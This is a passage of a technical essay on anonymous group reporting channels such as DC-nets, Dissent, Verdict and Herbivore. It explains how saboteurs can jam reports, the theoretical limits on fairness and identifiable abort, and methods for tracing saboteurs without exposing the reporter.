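Most forms of jamming are visible. Random data almost never looks like a report, and the group can make a match even less likely by starting every report with a fixed 16-byte pattern, which random data would match once in 2^128 tries. If a reserved slot contains neither a report nor an agreed dummy message, every member can see that something went wrong, and the reporter can try again or use another channel. Sabotage is harder to recognize when a member clogs the channel with valid messages or cancels a single-bit signal.

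How a group responds to a failure can still give the reporter away. Ruffing and colleagues found such an attack on an early version of Dissent, an anonymous messaging protocol for groups. An attacker who controls the network lets a run proceed until the last step and then blocks one member's final message. The attacker can read all the reports, but the other members can't. They assume the blocked member has gone offline, so they exclude that member and send their own messages again. If one report from the first run is missing from the second, the excluded member must have written it.

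The same attack would work on a DC-net whose members automatically resend their reports, and an employer that runs the office network could easily cut off one laptop at a time. A reporter can defeat the attack by not resending until the missing colleague is back, but then any colleague can delay the report for as long as they stay away.

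## Must any protocol that tolerates many corrupt members be open to sabotage?

If half or more of a group's members may be corrupt, no general protocol can rule out every kind of sabotage. Much of what is known about this comes from research on secure multi-party computation, in which a group calculates something from its members' private data without anyone revealing that data. A cleverer protocol might be harder to jam than Chaum's simple channel, but some sabotage would still be possible. That sabotage is limited, and for incident reports it mostly means delay.

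Cryptographers judge these protocols by comparing them to an imaginary, perfectly honest clerk. Each member privately gives the clerk an input, and the clerk does the calculation and announces the result. A protocol is secure if corrupt members can gain nothing by breaking its rules that they couldn't gain by choosing which input to give the clerk.

The choice of calculation therefore matters a great deal. A DC-net replaces a clerk who XORs everyone's inputs. Even with that clerk, D could spoil B's report without cheating, by handing in a random string. Broadbent and Tapp (2007) point out in *Information-theoretic security without an honest majority* that every announcement in such a protocol matches some valid input. So if everyone announces at the same moment, the only way to cheat is to refuse to announce.

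A reporting channel needs a different kind of clerk, one who collects a message or a blank from each member, shuffles them and publishes the list. D can still submit nonsense, but it fills only D's own place in the list and leaves B's report intact. Known protocols can replace this clerk too, so the remaining danger is that D stops the protocol before it finishes.

### Four guarantees

Protocols differ in what saboteurs can achieve by quitting or breaking the rules partway through. For each guarantee, the last column gives the largest number of corrupt members that general protocols can tolerate in a group of 40.

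| Guarantee | What saboteurs can still do | Corrupt members tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Security with abort | Learn the result, then keep it from everyone else while staying hidden | 39 |
| Identifiable abort | The same, but every honest member learns the name of at least one saboteur | 39 |
| Fairness | Stop the run, but only before learning anything from it | 19 |
| Guaranteed delivery | Nothing, because honest members always get the result | 19 |

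All four keep honest members' inputs private and ensure that any published result is correct. The figures assume a broadcast channel, a way to send everyone the same message, and the first two also depend on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers to solve. If members have only private links between pairs and no such assumptions are made, the limit for guaranteed delivery drops to 13 corrupt members, just under a third of the group.

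The gap between 19 and 39 matters for a lab if management could pressure half the staff who take part. A theorem about coin tossing implies that, for some calculations, no protocol can close this gap.

### Why a fair XOR is impossible

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, considered two computers that exchange messages to agree on a random bit. If one stops partway, the other must still output a bit, so at every stage each computer has a fallback value that it would use if it received no more messages.

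The two fallback values are unrelated before the first message and should match by the end, so some message in between must make them more likely to match. At that point, one computer is ahead of the other. If the computer that is ahead is corrupt, it can check its new value before it acts. If the value is favorable, it sends one more message so that the other computer catches up, and then quits. Otherwise, it quits at once, leaving the other computer with an older value.

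Cleve described 4*r* + 1 simple strategies of this kind for a protocol with *r* rounds and calculated how far, on average, they push the honest computer's bit away from an even chance. The average is at least

ε / (4*r* + 1),

where ε is the amount by which the two computers' chance of agreeing exceeds one half. At least one strategy must do as well as the average. If honest computers always agree, ε is one half and the shift is at least 1/(8*r* + 2). In a protocol with ten rounds, a corrupt computer can therefore make one of the two results come up at least 51.2% of the time.

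More rounds reduce the shift of 1.2 percentage points, but only in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas cryptographers want an attacker's advantage to become negligible. The formula gives a minimum, and real protocols can allow larger shifts. Cleve's own protocol allowed a shift of roughly 1/√*r*, and *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation* (Cohen, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) cites a later proof that groups with many members relative to the number of rounds can't do much better.

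The theorem extends to groups if we treat each half of the group as one computer, so 20 corrupt members out of 40 are enough to sabotage the protocol. They follow the rules until they decide to quit, and they don't need to break any codes.

*Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) notes that Cleve's proof that a fair coin toss is impossible also rules out a fair XOR, because two sides could use a fair XOR to toss a coin. Each side would enter a random bit, and the protocol would give them the XOR. If one side is honest, the result is random whatever the other side enters. If the corrupt side quits early, fairness means it has learned nothing, so the honest side can toss its own coin and the result will still be unbiased.

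The same problem arises with the clerk who publishes a shuffled list. If every member enters a single bit, anyone can compute the XOR by checking whether the list has an odd number of 1s. A fair protocol for the list would therefore also compute XOR fairly, so no such protocol can exist once half the members may be corrupt.

### Unfair does not mean unreliable

Fairness matters in a coin toss because a saboteur who sees an unwelcome result and quits gets a second chance when the others toss again. But if D reads B's incident report and then stops the run, B can send the same report again, and D has only had an early look at a text meant for everyone.

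Identifiable abort limits how often this can happen. Each failed run exposes at least one saboteur, whom the group excludes before trying again, so *f* saboteurs can make at most *f* attempts fail. If 10 of the 40 members are saboteurs, B's report appears by the eleventh attempt. Even with 30 saboteurs, it appears by the thirty-first. *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort*, by Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas, notes that excluding the cheater and restarting allows full recovery in many applications. Applying this to incident reports is a short inference from the definitions.

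This is consistent with Waidner's argument that any member of a channel with unconditional anonymity can spoil the result. When the report appears without D, everyone can tell that D didn't write it. But D was a saboteur, and the honest members remain anonymous among themselves.

Saboteurs gain something from failed attempts because they can read the report before the rest of the staff do. If the group makes one attempt a day, ten saboteurs who quit one at a time can give a manager up to ten days to prepare a denial or tamper with the evidence. The remaining saboteurs can also change their own messages after reading B's, so the final list might contain B's report and several invented ones that contradict it. Encrypting the report for an outside reader prevents both, as long as that reader isn't working with the saboteurs.

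Restarting also depends on several conditions that are easy to write into a proof and harder to meet in an office:

- **A fixed list of members.** If an excluded saboteur can come back under another name, or a manager can keep adding new accomplices, *f* has no limit.
- **A reliable public record.** Everyone must see the same announcements and agree on which ones arrived before the deadline.
- **A reporter who resends.** The guarantee is worthless if B gives up after the third failure.
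- **The power to exclude.** The software has to drop a named saboteur automatically, or someone has to be willing to do it, even if the saboteur is a senior manager.

The public record is the hardest of these to get right. *On the Communication Complexity of Secure Multi-Party Computation With Aborts* (Bartusek, Bergamaschi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple substitute for it, in which members forward to each other whatever they received and stop if two copies differ. This prevents members from accepting different results, but D can halt every round by forwarding a false copy of B's announcement. C then sees two versions and can't tell whether B sent both or D made one up.

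Narayanan, Prabhakaran and colleagues write in *Complete Characterization of Broadcast and Pseudo-Signatures from Correlations* that secure links between pairs of members give unconditionally secure broadcast only if more than two-thirds of the members are honest. Digital signatures remove this limit, because one member can then check whether another signed two different versions of a message. Baum, Orsini and colleagues note in *Efficient Constant-Round MPC with Identifiable Abort and Public Verifiability* that any protocol with identifiable abort can be used to build broadcast, so a group that wants identifiable abort needs broadcast too. They suggest either a signature-based protocol, whose number of steps grows in proportion to the group's size, or a public bulletin board.

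The theory also assumes that an honest member's messages always arrive on time. On a real network, an employer could cut off an honest member's laptop, and the group would wrongly exclude that member. The limit of *f* failures would no longer hold, and the employer could identify a reporter as in the attack on Dissent.

### Whom to blame when two members disagree

Identifiable abort must expose a saboteur without exposing the reporter. Opening the keys after a failed round does not do this. The classic method, which goes back to a 1987 protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. At the start, each member commits to an input and to any random data they will use. Every later message comes with a proof that the sender computed it correctly from the committed data. If D's proof fails or never arrives,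 everyone learns that D broke the rules without learning what B entered.

The keys in a DC-net can't support this kind of proof on their own. Suppose A and D share a key bit, and after a failed test round A says it was 1 and D says it was 0. One of them is lying, but nobody else saw the bit, so C can't tell which. To find out, C would need evidence about the key that neither A nor D could have forged.

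Ishai, Ostrovsky and Seyalioglu (2012) proved that unconditionally secure protocols can't always identify a cheater when they abort, even if every pair of members has access to oblivious transfer, which lets one person pick one of several secrets without the other learning which. It follows that random data shared only between pairs isn't generally enough for unconditional identifiable abort, though it may be enough for a particular calculation.

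Two years later, Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas showed that random data linked across the whole group is enough. In their setup, a dealer gives D a signed random string and gives every other member a different secret key for checking the signature. D can't forge a signature on another string, because D doesn't know the signing key or the others' checking keys. When D later reveals the string, all the honest members agree on whether it is genuine. But the channel was supposed to avoid relying on a trusted person like the dealer, so the members have to produce the data jointly. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas rely on computational assumptions for that step.

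A lab channel can rely on computational assumptions to protect against jamming even if it wants unconditional anonymity. A and D could sign a commitment to their shared key when they set it up, so that a later lie about the key would contradict the liar's own signature. Someone who learned to forge signatures years later could not jam a finished round, but someone who broke the encryption behind the keys could still identify an old reporter. Waidner and Pfitzmann designed their protocol this way, with unconditional anonymity and computationally secure delivery.

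### What identifying saboteurs costs

General protocols with identifiable abort have become much more efficient since 2014, but they still need a lot of communication for this job. They represent a calculation as a circuit of simple logic gates. In Baum and colleagues' protocol, the members together broadcast 4*n*²κ bits for each AND gate, where *n* is the number of members and κ is the length of a cryptographic key, typically 128 bits. With 40 members, that is about 100 kilobytes per gate. Shuffling 40 reports of 2,000 bytes would take roughly three million AND gates, so one attempt would require about 300 gigabytes of broadcasts. A plain DC-net with 40 slots of the same size needs 3.2 megabytes.

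Most of that overhead comes from general-purpose computation, and identifying saboteurs adds less. Baum and colleagues expect their additions to double or triple the traffic for one of the main steps. *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort from Vindicating Release* (Cohen, Doerner and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase of only 50 to 100%, if the group can tolerate members revealing their inputs when a run fails.

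Revealing inputs after a failure would expose anyone who had entered an incident report, but it does no harm while members are still preparing random data, before anyone has entered a report. The 2023 paper uses its efficient method for this preparation, and the finished data can then support a protocol that keeps inputs private even when it fails. A lab could prepare data overnight, remove anyone who disrupted the process and open the channel for reports in the morning.

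Size can also be a problem. *Constructing Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, Maier and colleagues, 2020) favors setups that link random data across as few members as possible, because smaller setups are more realistic. *Tight Setup Bounds for Identifiable Abort* (Brandt, 2021) shows that efficient protocols can serve only fairly small groups if honest members are a vanishing fraction of the total. That limit shouldn't affect a lab where a quarter of the members are honest, but the amount of traffic would still be a problem. For these reasons, designers of anonymous channels usually build narrower tracing methods that check only what a DC-net needs.

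Another way to save effort is to have a few members do the work for everyone. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues choose a random committee and restart only when one of its members cheats. If 400 of 1,000 members are corrupt, the chance that a committee of 100 has more than 80 corrupt members is about 1 in 60,000 by their formula. Saboteurs could therefore almost never force more than 80 restarts, compared with 400 without a committee. The reporter's anonymity then depends on the committee, much as it depends on the servers in designs that use a few of them.

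### Guaranteed delivery with an honest majority

If more than half the members are honest, the group can avoid having to restart after saboteurs have read the report. In the oldest approach, each member of a group of 40 splits their input into 40 pieces, one for each member, so that any 21 pieces rebuild it and 20 reveal nothing. If 19 saboteurs quit, the other 21 members still have enough pieces to finish the calculation.

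Unfortunately, 21 colluders could also combine their pieces to rebuild each member's input separately, which would reveal that B wrote the report. The group could require 31 pieces instead, which would protect B against 30 colluders, but then 10 saboteurs could block delivery by leaving. Each additional colluder the group guards against in this way reduces by one the number of saboteurs who can leave without blocking delivery.

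Cryptographers trying to escape this trade-off want "the best of both worlds", a single protocol that guarantees delivery if most members are honest and still protects privacy if most are not. One approach is to run a protocol with identifiable abort, which keeps inputs private from any number of colluders, but to give each member one piece of the list of messages instead of publishing it. If 19 saboteurs stop the run, they have too few pieces to read anything, and the group excludes one of them and starts again. Once everyone has their pieces, the 21 honest members can rebuild the list without the saboteurs.

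If 21 members are corrupt, they can rebuild the list early and then stop the run, as they could with ordinary identifiable abort. But they have pieces of only the shuffled list, not B's input, so they still don't know who wrote the report.

This works better for reports than for many other calculations. Gordon and Katz (2009), in *Complete Fairness in Multi-party Computation without an Honest Majority*, discuss a 2006 protocol with a similar guarantee. With *t* corrupt members, it is as secure as a fair clerk whom the saboteurs can consult a number of times proportional to *t*, using different inputs each time. For some calculations, repeated consultations would reveal other people's inputs. Gordon and Katz accept that the protocol may keep inputs private when the group is only adding numbers, but object that saboteurs can still bias the total. A shuffled list is like a sum in this respect.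 Each attempt returns the same honest messages alongside whatever the saboteurs entered, so repetition tells them nothing more about who wrote the report. Biasing the result here amounts to the saboteurs changing their own entries.

Lindell, Orlov and colleagues designed a protocol that offers full security with an honest majority and "1/*p*-security" without one, meaning that it behaves like a fair clerk except for an error of at most 1/*p*, where the group chooses *p*. It works only for a fixed, small number of participants and for calculations with a limited range of results, and they proved that no general protocol of this kind exists when the number of participants can grow. With *p* = 100, the definition also permits a 1% chance of exposing the reporter in each run, which is far too high for a channel that runs every day.

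### A yes that saboteurs cannot suppress

Cleve's theorem rules out fairness for XOR without an honest majority, but some other calculations can still be fair. In 2008 Gordon, Hazay and colleagues showed that two people can fairly compute OR, which gives 1 if either enters a 1, and can fairly compare two numbers from a limited range to see which is bigger. For about twenty years before that, most cryptographers had assumed that the theorem ruled out fairness for every interesting calculation without an honest majority. Gordon and Katz then extended the OR result to groups of any size, with any number of corrupt members.

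OR can answer the question "does anyone have an incident to report?" Each member enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the result is 1 if at least one person entered a 1. Gordon and Katz's protocol works as follows:

1. Every member publishes a commitment to their answer. If anyone publishes nothing, or something invalid, everyone takes the result to be 1.
2. The members compute the OR of the committed answers, using a protocol that only the lowest-numbered member can stop.
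3. If that member stops it, the others exclude them, count their answer as 0 and go back to step 2.
4. If members disagree about the commitments, the honest ones exclude those whose data don't match the public record, and also go back to step 2.

Saboteurs can still stop a run after seeing the result, but it doesn't help them. If any saboteur entered a 1, the result had to be 1, so they learned nothing about anyone else. If all the saboteurs entered 0, the result depended entirely on the honest members, and it will be the same when the group runs the calculation again with 0 in place of the missing answers. But with XOR, removing a saboteur who entered a 1 reverses the result.

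The number of rounds grows in proportion to the group's size, since each corrupt member may force a restart. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues cut this to a number that barely grows, as long as a fixed fraction of members, even 1%, are honest.

Broadbent and Tapp had already built a simpler version from the dining-cryptographers protocol. Members who want to answer no always enter 0. Those who want to answer yes toss a coin in each round and enter 1 if it lands heads. The members announce their bits in turn, and the group repeats the process in different orders until everyone has had a chance to speak last. If the XOR is ever 1, or anyone refuses to speak, the answer is yes.

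D can cancel B's bit by speaking after B, as in ordinary jamming. But when B speaks last, D has already announced, so B's coin gives the XOR an even chance of being 1 whatever D did. If 40 members repeat each of 40 speaking orders 20 times, they need 800 rounds, and B's yes is lost less than once in a million attempts. With keys shared in advance, each member announces only 800 bits, or 100 bytes. The protocol has a small leak, because a member who answers yes can find out whether someone else did too. Gordon and Katz's version avoids this leak but gives up unconditional security.

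A yes of this kind is a poor substitute for a written report. It doesn't describe the incident, and any member can raise a false alarm anonymously. D could answer yes every week until the staff stopped paying attention. In both protocols, a laptop that is off at the wrong moment also produces a yes. A no is more informative, because it almost certainly means that no honest member wanted to raise anything.

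Requiring several people to answer yes would reduce false alarms. AND and OR were previously the only calculations with efficient fair protocols for large groups without an honest majority, according to Dachman-Soled. *Revisiting Fairness in MPC* adds a class of calculations that depend only on how many members entered a 1. One of these is "have at least three members seen a problem?", where one saboteur can't force a yes alone. But these protocols tolerate at most half the members being corrupt. In a group of 40, that is 20 members, compared with 19 for general methods.

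Written reports remain exposed to sabotage in Broadbent and Tapp's scheme, because a single member can force the result "Collision" every time in their protocol for anonymous messages, or make the run abort. However, the recipient of a message can use the yes-or-no protocol to signal that the text arrived damaged. All members of a lab's reporting channel could run the same check after every round, and a reporter whose message had vanished or changed could answer yes anonymously. Even a saboteur who jams only the unwelcome reports could not block this complaint.

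## Can a saboteur be traced without exposing the reporter?

The group learns from an anonymous complaint that someone jammed a report, but not who did it. Opening all the keys would identify both the saboteur and the reporter. Since 1988, cryptographers have found two ways to identify only the saboteur. The group can open only the parts of a round in which no honest member was sending a report, or it can make every member prove that their submission is harmless. Either way, the group eventually removes a persistent saboteur while the reporter stays anonymous, though the early versions were slow or had gaps.

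### Traps

Chaum proposed catching saboteurs by filling the channel with bait, a scheme with three requirements. First, everyone must agree on who shares keys with whom. Second, they must agree on what each member announced, and members must commit to their announcements in advance so that nobody can change one after hearing the others. Third, some rounds must be safe to open, meaning that publishing every coin flip in them would expose only a saboteur.

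The group can safely open a reservation block if every member reserves exactly one slot in it, whether or not they have a report to send. If the block contains the wrong number of 1s, the group can open it, see who flipped too many positions and start again. The honest members reveal only which slots they would have used.

To protect the slots themselves, members without a report set traps. Suppose C wants to set one:

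1. C chooses a position in the reservation block, a random message and a secret key, and publishes an encryption of the position and the message.
2. C reserves the slot by flipping that position, then sends the random message in it.
3. If the message arrives damaged, C releases the secret key. Everyone can now see that C had planned a harmless message for that slot.
4. The members open their keys for at least one damaged bit. C has already accounted for C's own flips, so anyone else who flipped that bit is a saboteur.

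D can't tell a trap from a report before committing to an announcement. Traps suit a lab well because reports there would be rare. If B has the only report among 40 members, D's 39 colleagues have reserved 38 traps and one real slot. D would have to jam all 39 slots to be sure of stopping the report, and if D jams just one, there is a 97% chance it is a trap. B also has to publish an encryption of something, or B would stand out as the only member who hadn't set a trap. The main drawback is that every member has to announce data for 40 slots to deliver one report.

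D can still lie about a shared key when the group opens the keys. Since the others can't tell which partner is lying, Chaum would have the group drop that key. Two honest members never disagree about their key, so each dropped key belongs to at least one saboteur. In a group of 40 with 10 saboteurs, there are 345 such keys, and in the worst case the group would have to drop them all one at a time. If members sign their shared keys in advance, each sprung trap exposes at least one saboteur, so 10 sprung traps are enough to expose them all.

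Colluders who traced a message to B could use B's signatures to prove to a manager that B sent it. Chaum's solution is to make each key bit the XOR of two bits, with one partner signing the first and the other signing the second. B's signature then covers only one of the two bits, so the colluders could have invented the other. In a dispute, anyone who shows their partner's signature forces the partner to show the matching one or look guilty.

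Traps can also expose the reporter. Golle and Juels write that Waidner and Pfitzmann found a way for an attacker to strip honest members of their anonymity in Chaum's version. Chaum's outline seems to allow at least one such trick. D publishes an encrypted trap for some position but doesn't flip that position. If B happens to reserve it, B's report appears there. When D releases the key, the slot looks like a trap with the wrong message in it, so the group opens it and identifies B. With 1,600 positions, D has a 1 in 1,600 chance of catching B's report this way, and ten saboteurs working together have a 1 in 160 chance. B would run that risk again each time B had to resend a jammed report. Waidner and Pfitzmann's own protocol also uses traps, but with stricter rules about which slots the group may open.

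### Proving that a submission is harmless

A trap catches saboteurs only by chance, and only after they have done some damage. Golle and Juels wanted anyone to be able to check every submission as it arrived, so they use zero-knowledge proofs to show that all but one of the slots in a member's submission contain only keys, without revealing which slot is the exception.

Ordinary keys make such a proof impractical because a pseudorandom generator produces bits with no simple mathematical structure. Keys based on discrete logarithms have such a structure. In a suitable group of numbers, it is easy to raise *g* to a secret power *x* but infeasible to work out *x* from the result. Diffie–Hellman exchange gives each pair of members only one key of this kind, but they need a new key for every slot. Hashing the first key to make more would destroy the structure.

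Golle and Juels solve this with a bilinear map, a function *ê* that combines two points on an elliptic curve so that *ê*(*aP*, *bQ*) = *ê*(*P*, *Q*)^(*ab*). Suppose members *i* and *j* have private numbers *x* and *y*, and everyone derives the same public point *Q*ₛ for slot *s*. Then the two members can each compute

key for slot *s* = *ê*(*Q*, *Q*ₛ)^(*xy*)

from their own private number and the other's public value, with no further messages between them. One of them multiplies the key into their submission and the other multiplies in its inverse, so the keys cancel as they do with XOR.

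For each slot, a member also commits to a hidden bit, which is 0 if the slot contains only keys and 1 if it may contain something else. The member then proves that every slot whose bit is 0 contains only keys, and that the bits add up to 1. D can no longer put noise in every slot, because the bits would then add up to more than 1.

The scheme can also replace missing data. During setup, the other members receive shares of each member's private number. If D sends nothing or sends invalid data, a majority can combine their shares to compute D's keys for that round alone, and one extra broadcast recovers everyone else's messages. A corrupt majority could expose B in the same way, so the design assumes that fewer than half the members are corrupt.

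Each member's work grows in proportion to the number of members, and the work of checking everything grows with the square of that number. Golle and Juels consider the scheme reasonable for "some dozens of players". The messages are also very short, since each has to fit into a single element of the mathematical group.

Golle and Juels's version for longer messages uses ordinary stretched keys and a weaker check, in which each member opens the keys for half the slots. A hash function picks the half, and members may try again if it includes the slot with their message. D can also keep trying until the half misses every slot that D has spoiled. Golle and Juels estimate that a saboteur could spoil up to about 80 slots this way, which is tolerable if there are thousands. But with 40 slots, D would need only about 4,600 tries on average to hide ten spoiled ones. A laptop could do that in about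 a second, and D would have a one in four chance of hitting B's report.

### Anonymous accusations

Dissent, a series of designs from Yale, avoids both problems by letting the victim point out the damage. *Accountable Anonymous Group Messaging* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford, 2010) describes the first version, which checks for sabotage before anyone can read the messages. Each member seals a message in an inner and an outer set of encryption layers, and each set has one layer per member. The members then take turns removing one outer layer from every message and shuffling the list.

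At the end, everyone checks that their own message, still sealed in its inner layers, is on the list. If it is, they vote "go", and once everyone has voted "go", they all publish their inner keys and read the messages. If anyone votes "no-go", the members destroy their inner keys and open the outer layers instead. This shows who tampered with the list and which sealed message belongs to whom, but nobody can read the messages anymore, so B reveals nothing.

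Corrigan-Gibbs and Ford require that a run either delivers every honest member's message or gives all honest members proof of somebody's misbehavior, which is close to identifiable abort. They tested their system on up to 44 computers. A one-megabyte message took about 4 minutes to reach a group of 20 and 14 minutes to reach a group of 40, mainly because members have to shuffle one after another.

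*Dissent in Numbers* (Wolinsky, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues, 2012) adapts the design for thousands of members by having a few servers do the shuffling. Members share keys with the servers instead of with each other. At the start of a session, each member submits a new public key, and the servers shuffle the keys and publish the list, whose order assigns the slots. B can recognize B's own key in the list, but nobody else knows whose it is. Each server also proves that it shuffled correctly, so a cheating server can't drop or replace a key undetected.

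After that, the group uses ordinary XOR rounds, which D can jam as before. Take the earlier example, in which B sends 010011 and D adds 110100:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D's noise | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the group opened the keys for the second bit, it would find that both B and D had flipped it. But B sent 0 in the first and fourth bits, where the result is 1. Opening the keys for either of those bits exposes only D. Wolinsky and colleagues call this a witness bit, and B can use one to accuse D without knowing who D is:

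1. B's device finds a witness bit. If D knew the message in advance, D could leave no witness bits by changing only 1s to 0s. To prevent this, every device scrambles its message with fresh random data, so each bit that D flips has an even chance of becoming a witness bit. D would avoid leaving any in 20 flips about once in a million times.
2. B asks for a shuffle. Each slot has a short request field that is normally all zeros, and any other value starts a shuffle. B fills the field with random bits, so D can cancel the request only by guessing them all. If the field has eight bits, that works about once in 256 tries, and B can simply ask again.
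3. B sends the accusation through the shuffle, which D can't jam. It names the round, the slot and the witness bit, and B signs it with the slot's private key.
4. The servers check the signature and publish all the key bits for that one position. They then look for a member or server whose announcement doesn't match its keys.
5. If the evidence points to a member, that member can answer by proving that a server lied about a key they share.

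A saboteur gains nothing from a false accusation. If D owns a slot, sends a 1 in it and then claims to have sent a 0, the opened keys reveal that D sent the 1.

In a test with 24 servers and 1,000 members, the accusation shuffle took more than an hour, while an ordinary round took a negligible part of the total time. This shuffle is slower than the one that assigns the slots because messages must first be converted into elements of a mathematical group.

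### Either/or proofs

Verdict is a later system from the same team that combines slots assigned by a shuffle with proofs like those of Golle and Juels. Corrigan-Gibbs, Wolinsky and Ford (2012), in *Proactively Accountable Anonymous Messaging in Verdict Extended Version*, know of no earlier working system that used such proofs. In the fastest of their three versions, a member's submission for a slot is

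*C* = *m* · *g*^*r*,

where *m* is the message and *r* is the sum of the secrets that the member shares with the servers. The base *g* changes every round. Members with nothing to send use *m* = 1. The servers' submissions contain the matching negative powers of *g*, so multiplying everything together leaves only the message.

Each submission comes with a proof that either the submission is blank, meaning that *C* = *g*^*r* for a value of *r* that the member committed to earlier, or the member knows the private key for the slot. B can prove the second statement in B's own slot and the first everywhere else. D doesn't own B's slot, so D can put only a blank there. The proofs look the same in both cases, so they don't reveal which slot is B's.

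Someone can prove that one of two statements is true without revealing which. The method builds on a standard proof that you know the private key *y* behind a public key *Y* = *g*^*y*. You choose a random number *k* and publish *T* = *g*^*k*. You receive a random challenge *c* and reply with *s* = *k* + *cy*. Anyone can check that *g*^*s* = *T* · *Y*^*c*, but they learn nothing about *y* because *k* hides it.

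Someone who knew the challenge in advance could fake this proof by choosing *s* first and working out a *T* to fit. An either/or proof uses this loophole. The prover runs two proofs side by side, and their challenges must add up to one random number. The prover can choose one challenge in advance and fake that half, but this fixes the other challenge, which the prover can answer only by knowing the secret. A checker sees two valid halves and can't tell which is fake. In Verdict, a hash function supplies the random number, so the prover doesn't have to wait for a checker to send it.

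If the servers check the proofs before combining the submissions, they can throw out D's noise and publish B's report in the same round. D can still send nonsense in D's own slot or send nothing. To save time, the servers can instead combine the submissions first and check the proofs only if a message arrives damaged. The damaged round is then lost, but the servers can still identify D.

The proofs take a lot of computing. On a workstation of the time, XOR encrypted 600 kilobytes a second and the fastest version of Verdict encrypted 20, so Verdict would take a tenth of a second to prepare a 2,000-byte report. Checking takes slightly less time per submission, so one processor core would need up to 100 seconds to check a single slot for 1,000 members. That delay would be a nuisance in a chat program, but not in a channel that carries a few reports a month.

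Verdict also has a hybrid mode, which uses fast XOR rounds until somebody jams one. The victim then sends the accusation through a slot protected by either/or proofs instead of waiting for a shuffle. The rest of the tracing works as it does in Dissent.

### How long tracing takes

The published timings come from test networks, and most of them date from 2012 and 2013:

| Test | Members | Servers | Time |
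|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent's accusation shuffle, in its own tests | 1,000 | 24 | More than 60 minutes |
| Dissent finding a saboteur, in Verdict's tests | 1,000 | 8 | 20 minutes |
| Verdict's hybrid mode finding a saboteur | 1,000 | 8 | 26 seconds |
| One round with either/or proofs | 100 | 8 | 1 second |
| One round with either/or proofs | 1,000 | 8 | 10 seconds |

The 60-minute and 20-minute figures that Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues cite for Dissent probably differ because of the number of servers. Feigenbaum and Ford (2013), in *Seeking Anonymity in an Internet Panopticon*, explain that in a shuffle, each server removes a layer of encryption, mixes the messages and passes them to the next. If each server takes about the same time, 24 servers should take three times as long as 8, which matches the gap. Differences in the machines or the software may also have contributed.

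None of these tests involved 1,000 real people. Verdict's tests simulated a larger group by running several copies of the program on each of 128 client machines. Some tests used 1,024-bit cryptographic groups, which are too small to be secure today, although others used a modern elliptic curve. The timings are therefore a rough guide, and newer processors would compute faster.

A 2019 version of *PriFi*, the design for office networks, reports finding saboteurs in seconds. It uses Chaum's idea of traps, but with single bits, and a relay such as the office router does the checking without consulting the servers. On the same test network, *PriFi* added about 0.12 seconds of delay for 100 users, compared with 14.5 seconds for the 2012 version of Dissent.

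But *PriFi* assumes the relay won't block or corrupt traffic, because people would notice and deal with it "administratively". In a lab, the employer owns the router, and the administrators may be the people who want to stop the report. A lab channel also has little need for that speed. If it runs once a day, the group can trace a saboteur before the next round whether tracing takes 26 seconds or an hour, so the delay depends more on the number of saboteurs than on tracing speed.

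### Moving to another group

Users don't need to trace a saboteur if they can leave the jammed group. Goel, Robson and colleagues object in *Herbivore* that traps make a protocol much more complicated and use up a substantial part of its capacity. Their system divides a large network into small DC-nets, each with between *k* and about 3*k* members, where *k* is the smallest acceptable anonymity set. If someone jams a group, the other members can leave and join new groups until they find one that works.

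Newcomers can't choose their group, because each has to solve a computing puzzle whose answer determines where they go. This makes it hard for attackers to surround a particular person. Goel and colleagues calculate that attackers who control 90% of the network have about a 1.5 in a million chance of filling all the other places in a group of 128.

That calculation assumes that people stay in their assigned groups. If they leave whenever a group fails, saboteurs can jam the groups they only partly control and leave alone those in which they are all but one of the members. B moves on after each failure and may end up in a group that works because everyone else in it is a saboteur. They will then know that B wrote the report.

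In *Denial of service or denial of security?*, Borisov, Danezis and colleagues (2007) showed that attacks like this weaken several other anonymity systems. Every resent message gives the attacker another chance to identify the sender. They also found that mix networks, which hide senders by passing messages through a series of servers, can't tolerate a majority of malicious servers. Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues apply the same objection to Herbivore.

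Herding becomes dangerous as the share of saboteurs in the population approaches half. Suppose B keeps joining random groups of ten. If a quarter of the population are saboteurs, the other nine members are all honest in 7.5% of groups, so B finds such a group after about 13 tries. All nine are saboteurs in only about 1 in 260,000 groups, so a group that works is almost certainly safe. If half the population are saboteurs, the two kinds of group are equally common, and a group that works has an even chance of being a trap. At 60%, about 97% of the groups that work are traps.

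Larger groups would hide B better but are much harder to keep free of saboteurs. With a quarter of the population corrupt, B would have to try about 75,000 groups of 40 to find one without a saboteur. A lab with a few hundred staff can't form that many separate groups, and reshuffling the same people wouldn't remove the saboteurs. Removing them from one large group, as Dissent and Verdict do, protects B better.

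### If someone breaks the codes later

The proofs and shuffles in these systems depend on problems related to discrete logarithms being hard to solve. Golle and Juels's scheme also depends on a version that involves bilinear maps. The attacks that Anthropic published in 2026 were on lattice problems and a weakened form of AES, so they don't affect these proofs directly. A large quantum computer would affect them, because it could calculate discrete logarithms.

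In most of these systems, a quantum computer that could break the public-key encryption would expose old reports as well as make new rounds easier to jam. In Dissent or Verdict, anyone with such a computer and the old network logs could decrypt the shuffle that assigned the slots and see which slot belonged to the reporter. Using quantum-resistant keys for the XOR rounds wouldn't prevent this unless designers also rebuilt the shuffle on different mathematics.

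Franck and van de Graaf separate the two risks. In their scheme, only tracing depends on discrete logarithms, and anonymity is unconditional if members use truly random keys. When two members agree on a key *K*, they also agree on a random number *r* and compute a Pedersen commitment,

*c* = *g*^*K* · *h*^*r*,

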